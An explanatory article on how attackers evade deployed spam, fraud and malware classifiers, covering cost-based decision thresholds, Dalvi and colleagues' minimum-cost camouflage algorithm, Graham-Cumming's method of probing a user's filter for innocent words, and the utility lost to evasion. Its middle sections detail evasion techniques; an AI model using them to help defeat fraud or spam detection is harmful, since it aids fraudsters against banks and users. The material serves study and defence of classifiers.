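# Evasion of deployed classifiers: how attackers who alter only malicious inputs defeat a model that ignores them

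## The setting: a classifier, its payoffs and its attacker

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. Many organisations use classifiers to decide what to block, such as fraudulent payments, spam or malicious files. Evasion means altering one of these items so that the classifier lets it through. For example, suppose a fraudster has got into someone's bank account and wants to move $1,000 out of it. A single transfer of that size to a new recipient would probably set off the bank's fraud detector, so the fraudster sends ten transfers of $100 instead. This changes the payments but not the detector or the records the bank used to build it.

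Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) motivate *Adversarial classification* with the example of fraudsters who learn that huge transactions are more likely to be detected and start making smaller ones more often. Money launderers use an older version of this trick called "structuring", which FinTech Global's *Why structuring remains AML's hardest problem to spot* (2026) describes as deliberately splitting one large transaction into several smaller ones to sidestep reporting or record-keeping rules. A written rule is easier to evade than a detector trained on past data, because anyone can look up the rule's limit, while a fraudster has to discover or guess what the detector will accept. The questions are how attackers do this, how much the classifier's owner loses as a result, and how much the owner gains by anticipating what an attacker is likely to do.

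UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, puts the amount stolen through payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion across 4.06 million cases (*Annual Fraud Report 2026*, 2026). Banks stopped about 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal through unauthorised fraud, where the account holder did not approve the payment. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5% even as cases rose, which Payment Expert (2026) reads as a move towards more victims and smaller sums. This differs from splitting one transfer, and none of these figures measures how much fraud got past a classifier because someone had disguised it.

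### Features, labels and two kinds of error

A classifier works on a list of measurements of a payment or an email, called features and written x. For a payment, these might be the amount, the time of day and the age of the recipient's account. For an email, they are often just the presence or absence of certain words. Naveiro and colleagues, for example, ran their spam experiments on a public collection of 4,601 emails and reduced each email to 54 values, a one or a zero for each word on a list.

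Each item also has a true class, or label, written y. The classifier should stop malicious items (+) and let innocent items (−) through. During training, a learning program uses past items with known labels to fit a model of how features relate to labels. In deployment, the model receives new items without labels, and its output determines what happens to them.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. Its false negative rate is the share of malicious items it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent items it blocks. The practical effect of both rates depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are malicious. In the spam collection, 1,813 of the 4,601 emails (39%) are spam. Fraud is much rarer among payments. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that it affects about 1 in 10,000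 transactions, so a detector that approved every payment would be right about 99.99% of the time. Suppose a detector at that base rate misses 20% of frauds and blocks 1% of legitimate payments. Out of a million payments, it would catch 80 of the 100 frauds and block 9,999 legitimate payments, so fewer than one in a hundred of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent.

This is why plain accuracy is a poor guide in fraud detection, and why the theory starts from payoffs.

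### From probabilities to decisions

Classification has two stages, and it helps to keep them apart. The first is inference: given the features x, how probable is it that the item is malicious? Write this P(+|x), and P(−|x) for the probability that it is innocent. Some models learn these probabilities directly. Others, called generative models, learn how common each class is and how the features vary within it, and then apply Bayes' rule:

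P(+|x) / P(−|x) = [P(+) / P(−)] × [P(x|+) / P(x|−)]

The ratio on the left is the odds that the item is malicious. The first factor on the right is the base rate expressed as odds, and the second is how many times more common these features are among malicious items than innocent ones.

The second stage is the decision, and here the payoffs come in. Let u(decision, truth) be the payoff to the classifier's owner, with the decision written first. So u(−,+) is the payoff for accepting a malicious item, and u(+,−) is the payoff for blocking an innocent one. The expected utility of a decision is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities from the first stage. For an item with features x, blocking has the expected utility

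u(+,+) P(+|x) + u(+,−) P(−|x)

and accepting has

u(−,+) P(+|x) + u(−,−) P(−|x).

The owner should block when the first exceeds the second. Moving the P(+|x) terms to one side and the P(−|x) terms to the other gives

[u(+,+) − u(−,+)] P(+|x) > [u(−,−) − u(+,−)] P(−|x).

Each bracket is the amount by which a correct decision beats an error, once for malicious items and once for innocent ones. As long as both are positive, dividing through gives the rule: block x when

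P(+|x) / P(−|x) > [u(−,−) − u(+,−)] / [u(+,+) − u(−,+)].

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which started the formal study of this problem, uses exactly this rule for a spam filter with no attacker. Elkan's earlier paper, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), set out the general principle for any table of costs and showed that decisions under a two-by-two table depend on only one number, the threshold. Doubling every payoff, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change the decisions. If one of the two brackets is negative while the other stays positive, the best policy is to give every item the same label, which usually means the table contains a mistake.

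In a spam filter the usual view is that losing a real message is much worse than seeing an unwanted one. Dalvi and colleagues call a single spam in the inbox relatively insignificant, and a lost legitimate message potentially disastrous. Say a correct decision is worth 1, a missed spam −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. The threshold is then

[1 − (−10)] / [1 − (−1)] = 11/2 = 5.5.

The filter should block a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not, or has a probability of being spam above about 85%. In the table, only the penalty for blocking a legitimate message varies. Naveiro and colleagues used penalties of 2, 5 and 10 in their experiments, and Dalvi and colleagues used 10, 100 and 1,000.

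| Payoff for blocking a legitimate message | Odds of spam needed to block | Probability of spam needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 50% |
| −2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| −5 | 3 | 75% |
| −10 | 5.5 | 84.6% |
| −100 | 50.5 | 98.1% |
| −1,000 | 500.5 | 99.8% |

A higher threshold blocks fewer legitimate messages but misses more spam. Tested on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, all unaltered, Dalvi and colleagues' filter missed 94 spams and blocked 2 legitimate messages at a penalty of 10. At a penalty of 1,000, it missed 165 and blocked 1. The higher threshold also helps spammers, who have to bring the odds down only to 500 to get a message through.

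For card payments, by contrast, Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate. In his example, refusing a fraud is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraud costs the whole amount, while approving an honest payment earns 2% of it. The threshold for refusing therefore depends on the size of the payment. For $1,000, the threshold odds of fraud are (20 + 20)/(20 + 1,000), or about 0.04, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds 3.8%. For $100, they are (2 + 20)/(20 + 100), or about 0.18, so the bank should refuse only if the probability exceeds 15.5%.

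So a fraudster who splits the transfer may gain in two ways. Small payments look more ordinary, which lowers the estimated probability of fraud, and the bank has good reason to tolerate a higher probability on each of them. Both gains depend on the bank judging every payment on its own. If its features include the total sent to one recipient over a week, the bank can see the full $1,000 again. FinTech Global, citing the company AiPrise, similarly explains that structuring is hard to detect because each transaction looks ordinary and the pattern appears only when someone views the activity as a whole.

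This depends on the first stage producing decent probabilities, which it often doesn't. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple generative model long popular for spam, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks items in the right order. He advises finding the working threshold by trial on real data. The derivation shows what the threshold is for, but a deployed system may well use a different value.

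### Three assumptions

An attacker takes a malicious item with features x and turns it into one with features x′. The classifier receives only x′. The split transfer fits this notation if x stands for the whole series of payments, since otherwise one item has become ten. Three assumptions distinguish this problem from related ones.

The first assumption is that the training data are clean, because the attacker acts only after training. Researchers call this kind of attack exploratory, and call an attack that works by influencing the training data causative, or poisoning. A mail service that retrains its filter every night on the previous day's mail breaks the assumption, because that mail includes spam already altered to evade the filter. The attacker's behaviour then shapes the model, even if nobody intended it. This need not help the spammer. If spammers have been padding their messages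 with some harmless word, a retrained filter may come to treat that word as a sign of spam.

Second, only malicious items change, so x′ = x for an innocent item. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) calls attacks with this property integrity violations, though other authors define the term differently. Under this assumption, P(x′|−), the distribution of features among innocent items, stays as it was in training, and only P(x′|+) moves. An attack on an unchanged classifier can therefore raise the false negative rate but cannot change the false positive rate. Web search is a common exception. Dalvi and colleagues mention webmasters who manipulate pages and links to climb the rankings, and many honest shops do the same. The assumption also fails when a company rewords an innocent newsletter to keep it out of the spam folder.

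The third assumption is that the classifier stays fixed during the attack, so the attacker can take time to find a version that works, and that version will keep working. Real spam filters do not stay fixed for long. According to Dalvi and colleagues, spammers learned to insert "non-spam" words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, the filters' makers changed the filters to catch this, and spammers moved on to new tricks. A fixed classifier represents one round of that contest. The approximation is better when a round is long compared with the time an attacker needs, and that ratio varies a great deal between systems.

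In evasion, the data change in response to the classifier. The fraudster sends $100 payments because the detector accepts them, and would have sent something else if the detector were different. Methods for handling concept drift, in which data change over time and models become outdated, allow the data to change but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues therefore reject treating evasion as concept drift, which seems right.

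### Taking the input at face value

An adversary-unaware classifier applies the decision rule to the received x′ as if it were the original x. It may be very accurate on ordinary data, and its decisions are the best available if nobody alters anything. Its weakness is that it estimates the chance that an item is malicious from how often items with similar features were malicious in the training data, even though that frequency may no longer hold.

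Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguishes adversary-unaware from adversary-aware classifiers by the probability each puts into the decision rule. Let X be an item's original features and X′ the features the classifier receives. An adversary-unaware classifier uses P(+ | X = x′), the probability that an item is malicious given that its original features were x′. An adversary-aware classifier uses P(+ | X′ = x′), the probability that an item is malicious given that the classifier received x′. The payoffs and the decision rule are the same for both.

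An invented example shows how far the odds a filter computes can be from the true odds. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the filter blocks a message when its odds of being spam exceed 5.5. In the training data, a certain combination of words occurs in 1 of every 1,000 spam messages and 2 of every 1,000 legitimate ones, so the odds are 0.5 and the filter accepts messages that contain it. Spammers then rewrite another kind of message, which made up 20 of every 1,000 spam messages and used to be blocked, to match this combination. The combination now occurs in 21 of every 1,000 spam messages and still in 2 of every 1,000 legitimate ones, which raises the odds to 10.5. The filter should now block every message with the combination, even though this would block the legitimate ones too. An adversary-unaware filter still computes odds of 0.5 and accepts them all.

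The owner can estimate P(+ | X = x′) from an ordinary training set. Estimating P(+ | X′ = x′) is harder because the owner also needs to know which original messages the spammers would have turned into x′, and the filter never receives those originals.

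## To 2004: spammers adapt, and the first formal account of their best reply

By the early 2000s, many spam filters learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The usual method was naive Bayes, which counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the counts for the words in a new message into a probability that the message is spam. Spammers soon began wording their messages to get past the filters as well as to appeal to readers.

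John Graham-Cumming's *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) collected the tricks he had come across while working on POPFile, his free program for sorting email with naive Bayes. Some spammers added harmless words that a filter would count but a reader wouldn't notice. They wrote in white on a white background, or pasted a news report about Iraq into a fake formatting tag, which mail programs don't display. Others broke up suspicious words by spacing out the letters, as in M O R T G A G E, or by putting an invisible comment in the middle of "millionaire". POPFile could undo several of these tricks, for instance by joining spaced-out letters back into words.

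The programmer Paul Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, pointed out that spammers can get past such a filter only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. In August 2003, neither was working against his own filter, which caught more than 99.7% of his spam. Adding random dictionary words made little difference because they were about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail. Disguising the bad words backfired. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because hardly anyone but a spammer writes it the second way. The difference was unusually large for him because he received a lot of legitimate mail about spam. Graham thought that only rewriting a message in less spam-like language was likely to succeed, and that this was more work than most spammers would do.

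He had also seen a weakness in other people's filters. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, he warned that a filter that used every word in a message would be easy to fool with a big chunk of random text. His own filter used only the 15 most telling words.

Graham-Cumming, at the security company Sophos, analysed 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004 and found that 80% still used some kind of trick (*Novelty, Trends and Questions*, 2004). The share without any tricks was growing, though, and he thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot. Sophos collected this spam through decoy addresses, so the figures don't measure how often the tricks worked.

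Tom Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, objected that researchers mostly treated spam as a fixed collection of texts to sort. He wanted them to study filters "in vivo", on a live account that receives mail over time. The proportion of spam in such an account keeps changing, and in one user's mail it ranged from 32% to 90% a day within a single month. Topics also come and go, and nobody knows exactly how much harm an error does. Most importantly, spammers respond to the filter, whereas data miners were used to deploying their results in an environment that did not react. Fawcett also argued that spam could serve as a testbed for problems it shares with fraud detection, because anyone can collect spam, while he knew of no public dataset of genuine fraudulent transactions. The availability of spam helps explain why so much of the early evidence on evasion comes from email.

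### Using one filter to find another's weak words

In 2002 Graham argued that padding could work only with especially innocent words, such as the names of the recipient's friends or terms from the recipient's job. These words differ from person to person, and he thought spammers had no way to learn them.

In early 2004, at a spam conference at MIT, Graham-Cumming demonstrated a way to find words that would get spam past a particular user's filter. He first added random words to a short spam message without any feedback, as he recalls in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then put a "web bug" in each message, a remote image that shows the sender when somebody has opened the message. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter on its random words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small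 set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), credit this talk with first suggesting the study of such techniques. Graham-Cumming called the attack "poisoning", but it didn't change the target's training data, so in today's terms it is evasion.

He considered the attack impractical because it took 10,000 messages to learn about one person's filter, and blocking remote images cuts off the feedback. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), agreed that it made little sense against one user but thought it might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. Public web pages were another source of good words. In a February 2004 mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming wrote that he had looked at the uncommon words near his email address on such pages,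 and that about 40% of them were purely "hammy", meaning typical of his legitimate mail. This worked less well than the feedback method but needed no test messages. So Graham was too confident that spammers could not find a person's innocent words, at least for people who are easy to look up.

In Wittel and Wu's own experiment, the attack's success depended heavily on the filter. They took one short spam message, padded it with 10 to 400 words, and ran 1,000 versions at each length through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. When they added 100 common English words, SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and marked the other 57 as unsure. CRM114 caught every version at every length. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that the test emails had very little of the header information that most real filters rely on, so the SpamBayes figure probably overstates the danger.

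These spammers and researchers were all guessing at what would work, or finding out by trial. In August 2004 Dalvi and colleagues asked instead what the best is that an attacker can do if he knows exactly how the filter works.

### Two players and their payoffs

Dalvi and colleagues describe classification as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier chooses a function C that labels each item. Adversary chooses a function A that turns each malicious item x into A(x), which may be x itself, and leaves innocent items unchanged.

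Classifier's payoffs are the utilities u(decision, truth) from the ordinary decision rule, minus the cost of measuring the features it uses. That cost is negligible for email, but in counter-terrorism, another of the paper's examples, measuring a feature may take a large staff and expensive equipment.

Adversary has payoffs of his own, u_A(decision, truth). Typically u_A(−,+), his payoff when Classifier accepts a malicious item, is positive, and u_A(+,+), his payoff when Classifier blocks it, is negative. Innocent items are worth nothing to him either way. He also pays for every change. Write Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) for the cost of changing feature i from its present value xᵢ to v. Leaving a feature as it is costs nothing, and the cost of a whole disguise, W(x, x′), is the sum over the features. Adversary wants to maximise his average payoff after costs:

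U_A = Σ P(x, y) × [u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))],

where the sum runs over all items x and both labels y.

The theory needs change costs to describe evasion, because a spammer's altered message must still serve his purpose. Without them, he could replace the whole message with a holiday greeting, which any filter would accept but which would sell nothing. The cost has to represent everything he loses by altering the message, including sales.

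Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Dalvi and colleagues show that one always exists in a special case, where each possible change either costs one unit or is impossible. In general the calculation is hopeless, because the number of strategies is enormous. With only five yes-or-no features there are 32 possible items and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways of labelling them. An equilibrium strategy also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which they thought highly unrealistic. So they let the players take turns instead. Classifier starts by training on clean data as if nobody will alter anything, and Adversary then finds his best reply to that fixed classifier. (Classifier's reply to the reply, an adversary-aware filter, is the other half of their paper.)

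### The score and the gap

Adversary's reply is easy to describe because naive Bayes turns a message into a single score. "Naive" refers to the assumption that, within each class, the features are independent of one another. The probability of a whole message is then the product of the probabilities of its features, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = ln [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ ln [P(xᵢ|+) / P(xᵢ|−)].

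The left-hand side, written L(x), is the log-odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right is the base rate, and each feature then adds or subtracts its own amount, Lᵢ(xᵢ). Suppose a word occurs in 1% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. Its presence contributes ln (0.01/0.20), or −3.00, while its absence contributes ln (0.99/0.80), or +0.21, because a message without the word is slightly more likely to be spam. Adding the word therefore lowers the score by 3.21, whatever else the message contains. Graham-Cumming had already observed from the outside that a naive filter will accept a good word no matter where it appears.

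The filter blocks a message when its odds of being spam exceed the threshold set by the owner's payoffs, which is the same as saying that its log-odds exceed the logarithm of that threshold. Dalvi and colleagues call the difference the gap:

gap(x) = L(x) − ln (threshold).

If the gap is positive, the filter blocks the message, and Adversary has to lower the score by at least that much. If it is zero or negative, he doesn't need to change the message.

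A message with a log-odds score of 4.0 has odds of about 55 to 1 of being spam. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the threshold is odds of 5.5, as worked out earlier, or a score of ln 5.5 = 1.705. The spammer must therefore lower the score by 4.0 − 1.705 = 2.295. Suppose he can add any of three words, which would lower it by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, at a cost of 1 each. The best two lower it by only 2.1, so he needs all three, at a minimum cost of 3. They lower the score by 2.6, to 1.4, and the filter accepts the message even though its own estimate of the odds is still about 4 to 1, an 80% probability of spam.

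Whether the spammer bothers depends on what he gains by getting through:

gain = u_A(−,+) − u_A(+,+).

The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than the gain. He adds three words for a gain of 20, but for a gain of 2 he sends the message unaltered and the filter blocks it.

Evasion also gets easier as the filter owner's penalty for blocking a legitimate message rises. If the penalty were 5, the threshold would be 3, the gap would be 2.90, and the three words would no longer be enough. If the penalty were 100, the gap would shrink to 0.08 and any one of the words would be enough, so the disguise would be worthwhile even for a gain of 2.

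### Finding the minimum-cost camouflage

The spammer in the example had few enough options to check them all. A real filter may use hundreds of words, and some features have many possible values, so Dalvi and colleagues state the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers.

Let Δᵢ(v) = Lᵢ(xᵢ) − Lᵢ(v) be the drop in the score when feature i changes from xᵢ to v. Let δᵢ(v) be 1 if Adversary makes that change and 0 if he does not. He then has to

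minimise Σᵢ Σᵥ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) × δᵢ(v)

subject to

Σᵢ Σᵥ Δᵢ(v) × δᵢ(v) ≥ gap(x),

Σᵥ δᵢ(v) ≤ 1 for every feature i,

with every δᵢ(v) equal to 0 or 1.

The quantity to minimise is the total cost. The first constraint requires the drops to cover the gap, and the next prevents a feature from taking two new values at once, since a payment can have only one amount. The solution is the minimum-cost camouflage of x, or MCC(x): the cheapest altered version that the filter accepts. Adversary's whole strategy is then

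A(x) = MCC(x) if the filter blocks x and W(x, MCC(x)) < gain; otherwise A(x) = x.

When every change costs the same and each feature has only one alternative value, the spammer can find the answer with a greedy method, making the change with the largest drop, then the next largest, until the gap is covered. This can fail when costs differ. For example, with the gap still at 2.295, he might have one change available with a drop of 2.4 and a cost of 5, and two others with a drop of 1.2 and a cost of 2 each. The greedy method selects the single change at a cost of 5, even though the two smaller changes also add up to 2.4 and cost only 4 together.

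Choosing changes by their drop per unit of cost gives the right answer in that case but not in general. If only one of the two cheaper changes is available, it still has a larger drop per unit of cost than the expensive one (0.6 against 0.48), so the spammer makes it first. It isn't enough, so he has to add the expensive change too, for a total cost of 7. The expensive change alone would have been enough, at a cost of 5.

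No simple rule of this sort works every time, because the problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, in which a hiker must choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry, given each item's value and weight. Suppose the spammer makes every useful change and then takes some back. Each change he takes back saves its cost but gives up its drop, and the total of the drops he gives up must not exceed the surplus over the gap. The savings correspond to the values, the drops to the weights and the surplus to the bag's capacity. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a quick method.

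This turns out to give the filter's owner very little protection. The hard cases depend on measuring the drops with great precision, and a spammer can afford to round. Dalvi and colleagues divide the log-odds into small equal steps and use dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of bringing the score down by w steps using only the first i features. Then

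F(i, w) = the minimum, over the values v that feature i can take, of Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) + F(i − 1, w − Δᵢ(v)).

These values always include the current one, which has a cost of 0 and leaves the score unchanged. The method skips any value that would raise the score. If w is zero or less, the gap is already closed and the cost is 0. If w is positive and no features are left, the cost is infinite.

With steps of 0.1, the gap of 2.295 rounds up to 23 steps. Feature 1 is the expensive change, which covers 24 steps at a cost of 5, and features 2 and 3 are the cheaper ones, which cover 12 steps at a cost of 2 each. With only features 1 and 2 available, the lowest cost of covering 23 steps is 5, by changing feature 1 alone, and the lowest cost of covering 11 steps is 2, by changing feature 2. When feature 3 is also available, the spammer can leave it unchanged, for a total cost of 5, or change it for 2 and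 cover the remaining 11 steps for another 2. The second option costs 4, which is the right answer.

The number of calculations grows with the number of steps in the gap multiplied by the total number of values the features can take. For 1,000 yes-or-no words and a gap of 23 steps, that is at most about 46,000 small calculations, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of words. Smaller steps make the answer more precise and the calculation proportionally longer.

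Dalvi and colleagues also give a test that lets the spammer give up early. He multiplies the largest drop in score per unit of cost by his gain. If the result is less than the gap, no disguise is worth its cost. In the three-word example the largest drop is 1.2 per unit, so a spammer with a gain of 1.9 could lower the score by at most 2.28 and can stop there. With a gain of 2 the limit is 2.4, just above the gap, so he has to do the full calculation to learn that the disguise isn't worth it.

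### Adding words, paying by length and swapping synonyms

To test the attack on real email, Dalvi and colleagues had to decide what a spammer can change and how much to subtract from the spammer's gain for each change. They tried three versions, and in each the spammer gains 20 from a spam email that gets through and nothing from one that doesn't.

The simplest version has one yes-or-no feature per word. The spammer may add words but not remove any, as if he were unwilling to change his sales pitch, and each added word costs 1. Dalvi and colleagues say he can add 20 words, but their rule that the cost must be strictly below the gain would limit him to 19. Since all words cost the same, the greedy method is enough. In the paper, the spammer adds words in "decreasing order" of log-odds, which would put the most spam-like words first. This must be a slip, because elsewhere they describe him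 adding "good" words with very low log-odds.

In another version, the spammer's cost depends on length, at 0.1 per character, which limits him to about 200 characters. This favors short good words over long ones, and because words now differ in cost, the greedy method no longer guarantees the lowest-cost attack. Finding the attack took around 500 milliseconds per email, compared with under 5 in the other two versions, but that is still fast enough for someone who composes a message once and sends it to many people.

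The last version comes closest to the rewriting that Graham had expected to be too laborious. The spammer replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning, at a cost of 1 per replacement. He might avoid "free" or "sale" while still telling his readers that the product is cheap. Each position in the text is now a feature whose value is the word there, so the rule of one new value per feature matters in this version. Most words have few synonyms, which keeps the search short. It also limits the spammer, who can't lower the score much if none of the synonyms is less typical of spam than the original word.

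All three attacks seriously weakened the filter. However, the costs assigned to the spammer's changes are guesses. A clumsy synonym in the headline probably loses more customers than one in the small print, yet both are assigned a cost of 1. A spammer can also add any amount of white text on a white background at almost no cost.

### Knowing the filter exactly

The calculation also requires Adversary to know the filter in full. Dalvi and colleagues assume "complete information", meaning that both players know each other's payoffs and costs, and that Adversary knows which features the filter measures and every probability it has learned. They also assume Adversary believes that Classifier is unaware of him, which is true in this first round.

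Dalvi and colleagues (2004) concede that complete information is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could usually make a rough guess. Naveiro and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic in security. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, write that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge, except perhaps insiders, but allow that an attacker who acts after the system is in place has time to watch it and learn. Graham-Cumming's experiment suggests how much attackers still had to learn in 2004. His 10,000 messages produced a short list of useful words for one person's filter, while the integer program needs the exact weight of every word.

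The attack is still useful as an upper limit on the attacker's payoff, because an attacker with the same options and costs can't expect to gain more by knowing less. It doesn't strictly limit the owner's losses. A spammer who overestimates his gain, or the chance that a disguise will work, may spend more on disguising a message than it is worth, and so get a message through that a perfectly informed spammer wouldn't have disguised.

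More often, ignorance should hurt the attacker. A minimum-cost camouflage makes no more changes than it needs, so it may leave the score only just below the threshold. In the three-word example, the score finished at 1.4, 0.305 below the threshold. If the word expected to lower the score by 0.9 lowers it by only 0.5, the score is 1.8 and the filter blocks the message. A spammer who works from estimates therefore needs extra words as a safety margin. In Dalvi and colleagues' scenarios, those words soon use up the gain of 20, but a spammer who hides them in white text can add hundreds.

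## How evasion lowers the classifier's expected utility

Once spammers have disguises that work, whether by calculation or by luck, the filter's owner pays for it in missed spam. Only P(x|+), the distribution of features among malicious items, has changed. If A is the attacker's strategy, Dalvi and colleagues write the new version as

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

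The share of spam that arrives as x′, P_A(x′|+), is the total share of all the original messages that spammers turn into x′, including x′ itself if they leave it alone. The best rule would now use P_A(x′|+), but an adversary-unaware filter still applies the rule that was best before spammers altered their messages.

### From missed items to lost utility

Let d be the detection rate on unaltered items, which is 1 minus the false negative rate, and let f be the false positive rate. Before the attack, the owner's mean utility per item is

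P(+) [d u(+,+) + (1 − d) u(−,+)] + P(−) [f u(+,−) + (1 − f) u(−,−)].

The second half, which concerns innocent items, stays the same. In the first half, suppose that a share s of the malicious items the classifier used to block now get through. The detection rate falls from d to d(1 − s), and subtracting the new mean utility from the old one leaves

loss = P(+) × d × s × [u(+,+) − u(−,+)].

This assumes that attackers don't alter items the classifier already accepts. A spammer who guesses badly may alter such an item and get it blocked, as could happen to anyone who wrote "V1agra" to get past Graham's filter. In that case, s is the net share that gets through.

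The payoff for blocking an innocent item, u(+,−), does not appear in the formula. It matters only through the threshold, which affects how much spam the filter catches before evasion and how far a spammer has to lower each message's score.

Dalvi and colleagues tested their attacks on the same 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages as their unattacked filter, a collection called Ling-Spam. With a payoff of −10 for blocking a legitimate message, the number of missed spam messages rose from 94 to all 481 when the spammer could add words, while the filter still blocked 2 legitimate ones. So P(+) is 481/2,893, d is 387/481, s is 1, and the difference in payoffs is 1 − (−1) = 2. The loss is

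(481/2,893) × (387/481) × 1 × 2 = 774/2,893 = 0.2675.

Counting the errors gives the same answer. Before the attack, the filter classified 2,797 messages correctly, for a total utility of 2,797 − 94 − 20 = 2,683, or 0.9274 per message. After the attack, the total was 2,410 − 481 − 20 = 1,909, or 0.6599 per message. Dalvi and colleagues plotted the mean utilities but did not print the values, so the means here and in the table are computed from their error counts.

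| Payoff for blocking a legitimate message | Spam missed before the attack | Spam missed after | Legitimate messages blocked, before and after | Mean utility before | Mean utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 94 | 481 | 2 | 0.927 | 0.660 |
| −100 | 124 | 481 | 1 | 0.879 | 0.633 |
| −1,000 | 165 | 481 | 1 | 0.540 | 0.321 |

A filter that accepted everything would score (2,412 − 481)/2,893 = 0.667. By this measure the attacked filter is worse than no filter, because the only messages it still blocks are legitimate. The comparison is a little unfair to the filter, though, since spammers go to the trouble of disguising their messages only because it is there. If the owner switched it off, they could go back to their original sales pitch.

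At a payoff of −1,000, even the unattacked filter does worse than accepting everything, because it blocked one legitimate message. That error loses the owner 1,001, while catching 316 spam messages gains only 632. Without the error, the filter would have scored 0.886 instead of 0.540, so the bottom row is a poor measure of the filter's quality. The loss from the attack is more reliable because the same error counts both before and after the attack.

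The spammer's other options did nearly as much damage. At a payoff of −10, a spammer who paid for each added word according to its length got 383 of the 387 previously blocked messages through. One who could only swap synonyms got 314 through, or 81%.

These spammers could make many changes to each message. Rios Insua and colleagues allowed only one added word, using the same 4,601 emails as the earlier examples. The filter's false negative rate rose from 0.19 to 0.50 and its accuracy fell from 0.886 to 0.761. Accuracy equals mean utility when a correct decision is worth 1 and an error 0, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.394 × (0.50 − 0.19) = 0.122, close to the 0.125 they measured. (They print the false positive rate as 0.680 both times, which must be a slip for 0.068, since the higher rate would put accuracy near 0.51.) The attacked filter's false negative rate varied a lot across random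 splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

A small change can cause much of the loss in accuracy in malware detection too. Gallego and colleagues trained a classifier to sort programs into harmless software and three kinds of malware, using 76 yes-or-no features. Its accuracy fell from 69% on unaltered programs to 53% when the attacker could change one feature, and to 51%, 45% and 42% with two, three and four changes. The first change caused more than half of the total drop.

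### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

The owner could avoid some of this loss with a better rule. The rest would remain under any rule, because altered spam and innocent mail now have the same features.

In one example, innocent messages with a certain combination of features, x′, make up 0.050 of all mail. Spam with these features used to make up 0.001. Spammers then altered other spam that the filter had been blocking, amounting to 0.080 of all mail, so that it has the same features. Spam with the features x′ now makes up 0.081 of all mail, so the true odds of spam at x′ have risen from 0.02 to 1.62, but a filter that doesn't account for the adversary still computes 0.02.

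Suppose first that every correct decision is worth 1 and every error −1, which makes the threshold 1. The unaware filter accepts x′ and loses 0.080 × 2 = 0.160 compared with before the attack. An aware filter would block x′, because the ratio of spam to innocent mail there is 0.081/0.050 = 1.62, which is above the threshold. Accepting x′ is worth 0.050 − 0.081 = −0.031 and blocking it is worth 0.081 − 0.050 = +0.031, so blocking recovers 0.062 of the 0.160. The other 0.098 cannot be recovered with these features, because the filter can stop the disguised spam only by also blocking innocent mail that looks the same to it.

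Now suppose the payoff for blocking an innocent message is −10, which makes the threshold 5.5. The odds of 1.62 are well below it. Blocking x′ would be worth 0.081 − 0.500 = −0.419, compared with −0.031 for accepting it, so a filter that fully accounts for the attack should still accept x′. The whole loss of 0.160 is then unavoidable. Such a filter may therefore make the same decision as one that ignores the attack, and this is more likely when the penalty for blocking innocent mail is high.

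For any x′ that the unaware filter accepts, the avoidable loss is

[u(+,+) − u(−,+)] P(+) P_A(x′|+) − [u(−,−) − u(+,−)] P(−) P(x′|−)

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example with a threshold of 1, it is 2 × 0.081 − 2 × 0.050 = 0.062. An unaware filter can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by blocking combinations of features that spammers have abandoned. The two legitimate messages that the attacked Ling-Spam filter went on blocking are an example. No spam remained among the messages it blocked, so a filter that allowed for the attack could have let both through.

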